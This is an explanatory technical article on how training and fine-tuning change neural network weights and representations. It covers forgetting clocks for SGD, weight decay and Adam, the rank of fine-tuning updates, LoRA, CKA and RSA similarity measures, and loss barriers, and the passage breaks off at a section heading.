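The networks use batch normalisation, which probably explains much of the difference between SGD and Adam. It rescales the values entering each unit to a standard spread, so multiplying a layer's weights by 25 hardly changes its activations but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Because the weights are also 25 times larger, the relative change from an SGD step is only 1/625 as large. Adam corrects for the smaller gradient, so the relative change from its steps shrinks only to 1/25. Under slow SGD, a network with large starting weights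 therefore has much less opportunity to change.

Initialization memory measures only how the scale of the starting weights affects accuracy. Even when its value is 0.0, networks from different starts can still end up with different weights. OLMo 2 models trained from separate random starts, for example, had weights with a cosine similarity of about zero even after full pretraining.

### Three forgetting clocks

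Das and colleagues explain the results with three "clocks", which measure training by its accumulated power to remove the influence of the start:

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{L2} = \lambda\sum_k \eta_k, \qquad T_{\text{adapt}} = \sum_k \eta_k$$

Here $b$ is the batch size. The first clock applies to plain SGD, the second to weight decay or an L2 penalty, and the third to optimisers such as Adam that rescale the gradient.

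A network with only two weights shows where the clocks come from. It multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then by $b'$, and training minimises $(ab'x-y)^2$. The two weights can form the same product in many ways, such as 1 × 6 or 2 × 3, and the imbalance $D = a^2-b'^2$ records which way the network uses. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product $ab'$, one SGD step changes $a$ by $-\eta g b'$ and $b'$ by $-\eta g a$. In the new imbalance, the terms in $\eta$ cancel, which leaves

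$$D_{\text{new}} = D\,(1-\eta^2 g^2)$$

With infinitely small steps, the trained network would keep the imbalance $D$ it started with. Real steps reduce $D$, but only in proportion to $\eta^2$, which is one millionth at a learning rate of 0.001. Smaller batches reduce it faster because they make the gradient noisier, which increases the average of $g^2$. This is why $T_{\text{SGD}}$ contains $\eta^2/b$.

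Weight decay multiplies both weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, so it reduces the imbalance $D$ in proportion to $\eta\lambda$. Adam rescales the two gradients separately, so the terms in $\eta$ no longer cancel, and $D$ can change in proportion to $\eta$, much faster than under SGD.

The clocks fit the experiments well. For slow SGD with batches of 128, $T_{\text{SGD}}$ is about 0.0007 after 300 passes through the data and only 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why the extra training had so little effect. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, $T_{\text{SGD}}$ reaches 4.7, and initialization memory is 9.7 points, compared with 22.8 at the lower learning rate.

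The second clock, $T_{L2}$, is the exponent in the weight-decay formula. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, an L2 penalty of 0.001 brings $T_{L2}$ to 0.94 and leaves 17.4 points of initialization memory. A penalty five times stronger raises $T_{L2}$ to 4.7 and leaves 0.9 points. By the formula, the starting weights' coefficient is about 39% in the first case and 1% in the second. The $T_{L2}$ values and coefficients ignore the gradual lowering of the learning rate, so $T_{L2}$ grew more slowly in the actual runs.

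The third clock equals the greatest distance Adam can move a weight. It is 0.03 for the fine-tuning example and 150 for the pretraining example at a constant learning rate. Das and colleagues' Adam runs with batches of 128 reach about 94, roughly 3,000 times the fine-tuning figure. This suggests that short fine-tuning leaves the influence of the starting weights largely in place. But Das and colleagues tested the clocks only on small image classifiers that started from random weights, and they present the clocks as a way to organise the results, not as a proven law for such networks. A language model could lose the influence of its starting weights at quite different values.

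### A letter in the weight matrix

An earlier experiment made the survival of starting weights visible. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) trained networks with two hidden layers to classify handwritten symbols. Before training, they filled the weight matrix between the hidden layers with random values inside the outline of a letter "a" and zeros everywhere else, so that an image of the matrix showed the letter against a blank background.

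In a network with 512 units in each hidden layer, the letter was clearly visible after 1,000 passes through the data. It didn't interfere with learning, since networks with and without a letter reached about the same loss. Most weights ended up close to their starting values, and initially large weights tended to grow. In a network with 256 units per layer, training eventually became unstable, the loss rose sharply, and the letter disappeared. For this dataset and type of network, the boundary between stable and unstable training was about 300 units per layer.

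Jesus and colleagues suggest that SGD can find good solutions only near the random starting weights, but their recipe may explain part of this. They used plain SGD with no penalty on large weights, so nothing steadily removed the starting values. They trained for 1,000 passes, or about 1.2 million steps, at a learning rate of 0.1. Over that run, the weight decay of 0.0005 from Das and colleagues' standard recipe would have shrunk the starting weights' direct contribution by a factor of about $e^{59}$, to less than one part in $10^{25}$. Gradient updates might still have preserved some of the outline, but the experiment didn't test this. Das and colleagues' best recipe is also evidence against the suggestion, because it produced the most accurate networks while removing the effect of the starting scale.

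A visible outline is also fairly weak evidence that the weights kept their initial values. The starting weights inside the letter ranged from about −0.077 to 0.077, and those outside were exactly zero, so training could change each weight by a considerable fraction of that range before the letter became hard to see.

### Weights that still look random

A network that starts from ordinary random weights has no letter to follow, but random matrices have statistical properties that researchers can test for. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a set of simple patterns and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. For a large matrix of independent random numbers, mathematicians can predict how the singular values are distributed. In a 512-by-512 matrix with a standard random initialisation, nearly all of them lie between 0 and 2. The gaps between neighbouring values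 also follow a known distribution:

$$P(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}$$

Here $s$ is the gap divided by the average gap in that part of the range. Very small gaps are rare, as if neighbouring values pushed each other apart.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied these tests to trained image classifiers, including small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the much larger AlexNet and VGG19, trained on ImageNet. In the layers they tested, most singular values still followed the predictions for random matrices. The clearest deviations were among the largest singular values and their associated patterns. Thamm and colleagues conclude that the trained weights consist of a random bulk left over from initialisation and a small number of learned patterns.

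However, weights that look random may still have changed during training. If someone replaced the bulk with newly drawn random numbers, it would pass the same tests, so only a comparison with the actual starting weights can show that those particular numbers survived. Random-looking weights can also contain learned information. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to copy another network whose weights are random. If it made a perfect copy, its weights would look completely random even though it had learned everything there was to learn.

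Some evidence suggests that the bulk does little in image classifiers. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) cites earlier work in which researchers set the singular values in the bulk to zero without reducing accuracy. If so, much of what remains of the random starting weights in these networks is unnecessary.

### Lazy training and feature learning

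Researchers distinguish two regimes of training by how much the network's internal features change. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weight update:

$$f_{W}(x) \approx f_{W_0}(x) + (W-W_0)\cdot\nabla_W f_{W_0}(x)$$

The slopes $\nabla_W f_{W_0}(x)$ depend only on the starting weights, so they act as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how the network combines them. In the feature-learning (or rich) regime, the weights move far enough to change the features. Very wide networks tend towards lazy training because so many weights contribute to the output that each one needs to change only slightly.

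Thamm and colleagues moved a network between the lazy and feature-learning regimes by multiplying its outputs by a factor $\alpha$ and dividing the loss by $\alpha^2$. When $\alpha$ is large, a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output, so the network can fit the data without its weights moving far. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.7% with $\alpha = 0.5$, which encouraged feature learning, 55.2% with the ordinary setting of 1, and 50.4% with $\alpha = 5$, which made training lazy.

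Training barely changed the lazy network's singular values, although its accuracy reached five times chance. When Thamm and colleagues restored the starting weights in its second hidden layer, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%. The update in that layer was therefore useful, but too small to detect among the much larger random weights. They recommend analysing the weight update separately, and found a few learned patterns in it when they did.

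### From random to pretrained starting weights

The formulas for weight decay and for Adam's range of movement also apply to pretrained weights, because they don't depend on where the starting weights came from. But pretrained weights include useful values, and a long fine-tuning run with strong decay can remove these along with random ones, because decay pulls weights towards zero. The random-matrix tests are a poor measure of what fine-tuning preserved, because most of a pretrained matrix may already look random. It could look equally random afterwards even if fine-tuning had destroyed the few patterns that pretraining produced.

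The lazy and feature-learning regimes also apply to fine-tuning, but with a pretrained start we also need to ask how much the solution depends on what the network learned before. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a very simple network, which multiplies each input by two weights in turn and adds up the results. The product of an input's two weights is its overall effect on the output, which I'll write as $\beta_{\text{PT}}$ after pretraining and $\beta_{\text{FT}}$ after fine-tuning.

 

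Many combinations of weights fit the new training data equally well. The one that training reaches minimises a penalty which, for each input, behaves locally like

$$|\beta_{\text{FT}}|^{\,\ell}\;|\beta_{\text{PT}}|^{\,p}$$

The exponent $\ell$ lies between 1 and 2. A value of 1 favours solutions that rely on a few inputs, which is typical of feature learning, and a value of 2 spreads the work over many inputs, as in lazy training. The exponent $p$ lies between −1 and 0. At −1, inputs that mattered in pretraining are cheaper to use again, and at 0 pretraining makes no difference. Different combinations give four regimes:

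| Regime | $\ell$ | $p$ | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | 2 | −1 | Reuses old features with little change |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | 2 | 0 | Gains nothing from old features |
| Feature learning, independent of pretraining | 1 | 0 | Learns a few features afresh |
| Feature learning, dependent on pretraining | below 2 | below 0 | Reuses old features and refines them |

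Anguita and colleagues prove that $\ell + p$ is never less than 1. A network can't combine the strongest reliance on pretraining with the strongest feature learning, because $p = -1$ requires $\ell = 2$. The best compromise depends on the task. If the new task needs only a small subset of the old features, it is better to rely somewhat less on pretraining to allow more feature learning.

The second regime in the table matters most for interpreting distances between weights. It arises when the original random weights or the new output layer's starting weights are very large. Fine-tuning then needs only small relative changes, so the network can stay close to its pretrained weights without benefiting from pretraining.

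The regime also depends on how balanced the two layers were in the original random weights. The theory assumes infinitely small training steps, which preserve any imbalance throughout pretraining, as in the two-weight example, so it can still affect fine-tuning. Weight decay and Adam change the imbalance, so the effect may be weaker after a long pretraining run with a modern recipe.

Anguita and colleagues also tested their predictions on an 18-layer ResNet. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Smaller starting weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and larger starting weights throughout the network reduced it. Shrinking the output layer before fine-tuning helped when there was a moderate amount of new data. The ranking of early-layer scales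 wasn't always consistent, and the experiment didn't control how many features the old and new classes shared. Even so, it shows that choices about random weights can affect a network after both pretraining and fine-tuning.

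## How many directions the change uses

The size of a weight update shows how far a layer moved, but not whether the layer changed in one respect or in hundreds. To find out, researchers apply the singular value decomposition to the update itself:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term is one direction of change. When the layer's input contains the pattern $v_i$, the term adds the pattern $u_i$ to the output, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets how strongly. The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of directions with a nonzero singular value. It can't exceed $r$, the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions.

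If an update to a layer with 1,000 inputs has rank 10, it depends on only ten independent directions in the input, and any input at right angles to all ten produces the same output as before. Researchers therefore tend to interpret a low-rank update as a small, targeted change that preserves most of what the layer did, and a high-rank update as a diffuse one.

Exact rank is a poor measure of how many directions an update uses, because adding even tiny random numbers to a rank-1 update normally gives it full rank. Real fine-tuning updates also have full rank, so researchers use measures that are less sensitive to small changes.

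### Four measures of rank

For example, a matrix could have ten singular values: a 4, a 2 and eight 1s. The energy of a direction is its squared singular value, so the energies are 16, 4 and eight 1s, which add up to 28.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest | 10 |
| Entropy effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i)$, where $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | 8.5 |
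| 90% energy rank | Smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 8 |
| Stable rank | Total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction | 1.75 |

All ten singular values exceed the cutoff of 0.04, so the threshold count is 10. For the effective rank, the singular values add up to 14, so the shares $q_i$ are 4/14, 2/14 and eight times 1/14. Their entropy is 2.14, which gives an effective rank of $e^{2.14}$, or about 8.5. The 90% energy rank is 8, because reaching the required energy of 25.2 takes the two strongest directions, which total 20, and six of the weak ones, which bring the total to 26. The stable rank is 28/16, or 1.75. Ten equal singular values would give 10, 10, 9 and 10, so the measures differ this much here because the energy is so uneven.

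The threshold count and the stable rank are close to opposite ends of one family of measures. If $p_i$ is the share of the energy in direction $i$, the family is

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this measure counts every nonzero direction, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches the stable rank. A larger $\alpha$ gives the strongest directions more influence on the result. In the example, the measure falls from 10 at $\alpha = 0$ to 2.8 at $\alpha = 2$, then approaches 1.75 as $\alpha$ keeps growing.

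### The noise baseline

None of these values means much without a noise baseline, the value of the same measure for a random matrix of the same shape. In the 512-by-512 random matrix described earlier, the squared singular values average 1 and the largest singular value is about 2. The stable rank is therefore about 512/4, or 128, which is only a quarter of the maximum even though the matrix has no structure at all. For a random matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the stable rank is close to

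$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

Altaf fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of data and compared the updates with the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives averages over 168 matrices, with each rank as a percentage of the maximum.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Stable rank | Energy in strongest direction |
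|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instruction data | 97.3% | 81.6% | 54.1% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.1% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Update from Python code | 97.5% | 81.7% | 54.3% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Update from scrambled Wikipedia | 94.1% | 74.5% | 44.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Update from preference tuning | 96.6% | 81.0% | 53.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Same, with half the labels swapped | 96.7% | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
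| Noise | 99.6% | 92.8% | 71.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6% | 84.6% | 59.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% |

The update from instruction data has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, so stable rank and the threshold count give different results. Its stable rank is 9.7% of full rank, compared with 43.6% for noise, because the strongest direction holds seven times the share of the energy that it does in noise. But most of the energy is in the tail, and nearly all the weak directions are above 1% of the largest singular value, so the threshold count includes them. That count is 97.3% of full rank for the update and 99.6% for noise. With a cutoff of 10%, it drops to 78.7% for the update but only to 96.4% for noise.

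Removing the strongest direction raises the update's stable rank only to 12.6%, so a single outlying direction doesn't explain the result. Altaf found the same pattern in all thirteen pairs of released models. The pairs' threshold counts ranged from 91% to 99%, although bf16 rounding may have inflated a few. Their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise.

A low stable rank shows that a difference in weights isn't random, but not that it came from fine-tuning. The pretrained weights are also more concentrated than noise, and so is the difference between the two unrelated OLMo 2 models described earlier. That difference had a stable rank of 7.7%, almost the same as the 8.0% for the real update.

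### Low-rank and nearly full-rank updates

Earlier research described fine-tuning updates both as low-rank and as nearly full-rank. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method based on the first view, freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update. The rank of the update can't exceed the width of the thin matrices, which is often 16. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, connect LoRA's success to the intrinsic dimension hypothesis, which is that the fine-tuning update has a low intrinsic rank.

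Direct measurements of full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, gave much higher ranks. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 7 billion weights on up to 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code. Even at the first checkpoint, capturing 90% of the updates' energy took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA update uses, and the number grew with further training. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that updates from reinforcement learning and preference tuning had ranks of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

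Mukherjee and colleagues' updates were also sparse, which is compatible with high rank. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with nonzero values all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.9% zeros and still has full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the few changed weights span almost everything the matrices can represent. However, they don't state their cutoff for measuring rank or give the rank of random noise for comparison, which would also be close to 100% of the maximum.

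Biderman and colleagues compared a fine-tuned weight matrix with the original matrix plus weak random noise. They found that the two had similar spectra of singular values and concluded that the fine-tuned spectrum was not extraordinary. But the original weights dominate both matrices and can hide the structure of a small update. Altaf's comparison avoids this by leaving out the original weights.

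A high rank doesn't mean that the model needs all those directions. Biderman and colleagues note that low-rank solutions may still exist, even though full fine-tuning doesn't usually find them. When they trained the model on coding instructions, LoRA with rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less of the model's earlier abilities, while LoRA with rank 16 learned less and forgot the least. Limiting the rank can help preserve old abilities, but Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning with some settings.

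Most of the visible change in behaviour can come from a few strong directions. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, most of the improvement in reasoning came from the strongest direction of each update, although the effective rank was still substantial. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also calls this direction dominant, but its test scales the direction up to the size of the whole update, which makes a direction with 4% of the energy five times stronger. The test therefore measures the effect of an amplified direction, which may be larger than the direction's effect in the trained model.

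*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) split preference-tuning updates of rank 64 into the 16 strongest directions and the other 48. The strong directions alone produced most of the change in behaviour, while the weak ones alone left the model close to its original behaviour. But when the researchers kept only the 16 strongest directions after every training step, the model didn't reach the full result, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problems. This suggests that a model may need more directions to learn a change than to express most of it once training is finished.

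### Controls with different data

Altaf's comparison with noise can't show whether the update's concentrated shape comes from what the model learns from instruction data or from fine-tuning in general. To test this, Altaf trained the same model separately on Wikipedia articles and on Python code, with the same optimiser settings and number of tokens. As the table shows, the three updates have almost the same shape.

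The type of data made more difference on a second model, SmolLM2-360M. The stable rank was 2.0% for Wikipedia, 2.5% for instructions and 3.4% for code, and repeating each run with a new seed and data sample changed it by at most 0.03 percentage points. Instruction data still didn't stand out, because its stable rank fell between those of the two kinds of ordinary text. The code runs took fewer than half as many steps as the instruction runs because Python files are long. Adding more code to match the number of steps widened the gap between the code and instruction updates.

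Preference tuning gave an even clearer result. The model learned to favour better answers when trained with real labels but not when half the labels were swapped, yet the stable ranks of the two updates were similar, at 5.3% and 5.5% respectively. Altaf also compared the 16 strongest output directions of each update, using a score that is 1 if two sets span the same space and about 0.04 if they are random. The real and half-swapped runs scored 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two real runs with different seeds. So neither the stable rank nor the strongest directions showed whether the model had learned the preferences. Altaf tested only one model, which learned the preferences fairly weakly, and half of the labelled pairs were the same in the real and half-swapped runs.

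The most concentrated updates came from Wikipedia articles with their words in random order, which teach a model little beyond how common each word is. On SmolLM2, the stable rank was 0.9%, and a single direction held 21% of the energy. An update can evidently be concentrated in a few directions without the model having learned something specific or meaningful. Altaf tested whether these updates mainly pushed the model towards common words. The strongest directions in the late layers lined up with word frequency, but so did those from training on instructions and code, so the concentration remains unexplained.

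The directions depend on the data more than the shape does. On SmolLM2, the directions from two runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51, while those from runs on different kinds of data (instructions, Wikipedia and code) overlapped by only 0.12 to 0.13. Random directions would overlap by about 0.02.

### Reading content from the shape

Some evidence suggests that, when the training method stays the same, the shape of an update can reveal what the model learned. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, reversed the labels in two sets of preference data, so that some models learned to prefer harmful answers and others unhelpful ones. In a pilot with six LoRA updates, measures such as stable rank separated the two groups perfectly, but the size of the updates didn't. A larger experiment with 38 updates also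 used their directions, and the separation was again perfect.

The held-out test sets contained only two to five updates from each group. Updates within a preference-tuned group shared a random seed and differed mainly in training length, so the test updates were probably very similar to those used to train the classifier. The two groups also learned from different conversations, and the classifier may have detected that difference rather than the reversed preferences. It failed on updates that Paul made with another method, rating every one healthier than every preference-tuned update.

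The training method can change the shape of the weight change even when the subject matter stays the same. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight language models on mathematics problems, starting with supervised tuning on worked solutions and changing one part of the method at a time until they reached reinforcement learning. Replacing the worked solutions with the model's own correct answers made little difference to how the effective rank (here calculated from energies) changed. In both cases, it began to rise after about 25 steps at moderate learning rates.

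When Liu and colleagues instead weighted each answer by its reward minus the average reward for the same problem, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate, as it did in full reinforcement learning. A falling rank can therefore reflect how the recipe scores answers, regardless of their content. This effect may be hard to detect without matched runs, since Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) found in *GRRR* few clear signs of the training algorithm in the weight updates of released models.

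### The number of facts edited

If each new fact used its own directions, the rank of an update might show how much a model had learned. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) tested this in *Behemoth* with a small language model they had trained on artificial facts about 120,000 subjects. They fine-tuned it to change one fact or ten, then counted how many directions, out of a possible 256, were needed to capture 95% of the change in each matrix. Changing one fact took fewer than 40 directions, and changing ten took many more.

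However, the rank of the full fine-tuning update also rose sharply when all ten facts had the same old answer and the same new one. With LoRA, a rank of 32 was enough for these ten edits, while ten edits with different answers needed 64. The rank of the full update was therefore a poor guide to how many directions the edits required.

The runs also differed in more than the number of facts. The training data for ten edits joined ten single-edit datasets, and full fine-tuning passed through the data once, so the model trained for about ten times as long as it did for one edit. Most of the examples were facts that the model was supposed to keep, and these could also have affected the update. When Iofinova and Alistarh let only some of the model's layers change, the rank of the update for multiple edits fell, in some cases by a factor of ten, and the edits still succeeded. They suggest that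 an update spreads over more directions when more layers can change, perhaps because the model slightly overfits to the facts it is supposed to keep.

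## Comparing internal representations

Comparisons of weights ignore the inputs a network receives. A large weight change has no effect on the activations if it only affects the response to patterns that never occur in the inputs, while a small change can set a whole layer's activations to zero. Researchers therefore also run the same images or texts through a network before and after fine-tuning, record one layer's activations for each input, and measure how similar the two representations are. The result depends on the chosen inputs. For instance, a network fine-tuned on X-rays may still represent photographs much as it did before.

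Subtracting one network's activations from another's works only if every unit has the same role in both. Networks that started from different random weights have no matching units, and their layers may differ in width. The usual solution is to compare which inputs produce similar activations in each layer and which produce different ones.

### Centred kernel alignment

CKA is the most common measure of this kind in machine learning. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. For the linear version, let $X$ be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the same for the second layer. The first step is to subtract each column's average, so that a constant shift in a unit's activation makes no difference. The next is to take the dot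 product of every pair of rows in $X$, which gives a table $K = XX^{\top}$ of how similarly the layer responds to each pair of inputs. $L = YY^{\top}$ is the same table for the second layer. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\|K\|\,\|L\|} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|}$$

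The second form gives the same value and takes less computation when there are more inputs than units.

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to round shapes and one that responds to dark ones. Fine-tuning does not change the first unit, but it makes the second give the same activation for every image.

| Image | Activations before | Activations after |
|---|---|---|
| A: round, dark | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
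| B: round, light | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| C: square, dark | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| D: square, light | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Subtracting the averages turns each 2 into 1 and each 0 into −1, and turns the stuck unit's activations into 0. The two tables of dot products are then

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

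Multiplying matching entries and adding up the results gives 16. The tables have lengths of 5.66 and 4, so CKA is 16/22.6, or 0.71.

CKA stays the same if someone shuffles the units, rotates the activations or multiplies all of them by one number. It changes if one unit's activations grow relative to the others. Some older measures, such as canonical correlation analysis, stay the same under any reversible linear change, including this one. But when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a reversible linear change can turn almost any arrangement of the inputs into any other. Kornblith and colleagues prove that measures unaffected by such changes then give every pair of layers the same score. In their experiments, CKA could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random weights, but the older measures couldn't.

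### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists more often use representational similarity analysis (RSA), for example to compare brain activity with a computer model. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (Goerttler and Obermayer, 2022) describes RSA and CKA as two versions of one method, which compares every pair of inputs within each system, then compares the resulting tables. RSA typically fills the tables with distances and calculates the correlation between the tables.

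Before fine-tuning, images in the example that differ in one property are 2 apart, and images that differ in both are 2.83 apart. After fine-tuning, images that differ only in darkness are 0 apart, and all other pairs are 2 apart. The correlation between the distances before and after fine-tuning, over the six pairs, is 0.5. CKA for the same layers is 0.71, so scores from the two methods are not interchangeable.

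### Distances between fine-tuned and from-scratch networks

Neyshabur and colleagues used CKA and also compared the networks' weights, mistakes and loss. They pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. The new tasks were to detect five diseases in chest X-rays and to recognise 345 kinds of object in three sets of images from DomainNet (real photographs, clipart, and quick drawings from an online game). Each task had 50,000 training images. The table gives the Euclidean distances between the networks' weights.

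| New task | Two fine-tuned | Two from scratch | Fine-tuned and pretrained | From scratch and pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 | 797 |
| Clipart | 178 | 822 | 157 | 812 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 | 785 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 | 598 |

The fine-tuned networks are much closer to the pretrained network, and usually to each other, than the networks trained from scratch are. Fine-tuning still changed the weights by about 28% to 42% of their size, compared with 1% to 13% for the released instruct models. The first range uses an estimate of the pretrained network's norm that assumes unrelated networks have weights at right angles. Two from-scratch networks that are 815 apart then each have a norm of about $815/\sqrt{2} = 576$, and the pretrained network, which is 797 from them, has a norm of $\sqrt{797^2-576^2}$, or about 550. The other three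 rows give 561 to 570 for the pretrained network's norm, so the assumption seems to hold.

The same calculation gives a norm of only about 180 for the X-ray networks trained from scratch. These networks are only 255 apart because their weights are small, so the distance is not evidence that they are similar.

The two fine-tuned photograph networks are 193 apart. If their updates, each of length 165, had been at right angles, the networks would be 233 apart, so the updates pointed partly in the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.3. Some of this similarity may come from weight decay, which pulled both networks towards zero.

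Neyshabur and colleagues also measured how far each network's weights moved from their starting values. On the three DomainNet tasks, training from scratch moved the weights three to four times as far as fine-tuning did. But on X-rays, fine-tuning moved them about a fifth further than training from scratch did, even though it made half as many passes through the data.

### Shared mistakes

Networks that work in similar ways should tend to get the same images wrong. On clipart, where the fine-tuned network was 74% accurate and the from-scratch network 58%, the counts were as follows.

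| Pair of networks | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Share of mistakes in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned | 3,165 | 1,203 | 72% |
| Two from scratch | 5,359 | 1,631 | 77% |
| One of each | 3,263 | 3,461 | 49% |

Neyshabur and colleagues emphasise that two fine-tuned networks disagree on fewer images than two trained from scratch, and on X-rays this held for all five diseases. But on clipart, the networks trained from scratch made more mistakes overall and shared a slightly larger proportion of them. Networks can evidently make mostly the same mistakes even when their weights are far apart.

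The clearest difference is between a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch. Many of the images that only the from-scratch network got wrong were easy, while those that only the fine-tuned network got wrong were mostly ambiguous.

### Loss barriers

Another test is to mix the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

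As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the first network to the second. At 0.5, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two networks. If the error rises along the way, there is a loss barrier between the networks.

Neyshabur and colleagues generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some mixtures of their weights were slightly more accurate than either network. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers. Starting both networks from identical random weights made the barriers only slightly smaller, so a shared start is not enough to prevent one. Pretraining seems to bring a network into a broad region of low error, called a basin, and fine-tuning runs then stay inside it. Even when the networks had trained on different tasks, one on photographs and the other on clipart, accuracy rose in the middle of the line between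 their weights.

Two networks can work the same way even if there is a barrier between them. The digit network computes the same function after its hidden units are shuffled and its output weights are shuffled to match, but averaging the shuffled and original weights would blend unrelated units and usually ruin the network. The absence of a barrier is weak evidence that two networks have the same features, as the CKA scores for the X-ray networks show.

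### Small weight distances with changed features

The table gives the CKA scores on X-rays for ResNet-50's first layer and its four blocks of layers.

| Pair of X-ray networks | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and pretrained | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and from scratch | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
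| Two from scratch | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned network's weights are much closer to the pretrained weights than those of a network trained from scratch, but in the last block its representation of X-rays has almost nothing in common with the pretrained network's. This is possible because each layer receives activations that earlier layers have already altered, and alters them further. The weight differences in these networks also grew towards the output.

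In every layer, the two fine-tuned networks resemble each other more than the first resembles the pretrained network. Part of the change was therefore the same in both runs, presumably because the X-ray task required it. But the CKA between their last blocks is only 0.16, even though there is no barrier between the two networks.

The scores between the fine-tuned and pretrained networks decline steadily on X-rays, but on clipart they fall from 0.33 to 0.15 and then rise to 0.50 in the last block. This may be because clipart and ImageNet both show everyday objects, so the pretrained network's most specialised features remain useful.

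The scores near zero are surprisingly low, given that Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers learn similar representations even on different datasets. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of a robot-control model, which fell to 0.02 when the researchers deliberately mismatched the inputs. Neyshabur and colleagues give no reason for their low scores. The scores in their table are safer to compare with each other than with scores from other studies.

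### Fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints

A network may not need the final pretrained weights to benefit from pretraining. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from checkpoints saved at different points during pretraining on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy jumped after 30 and 60 passes through the data, when the learning rate dropped, but checkpoints from just before and after a jump were about equally useful for the new tasks. For quick drawings, the benefit to final accuracy levelled off after only 10 passes. For photographs and clipart, it kept growing until about 60 passes.

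Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the benefit of more pretraining levels off once the weights enter the basin where fine-tuning ends. Their results also show that a network's accuracy on its old task imperfectly predicts how useful its weights will be for a new one.

### When pretrained features are useless

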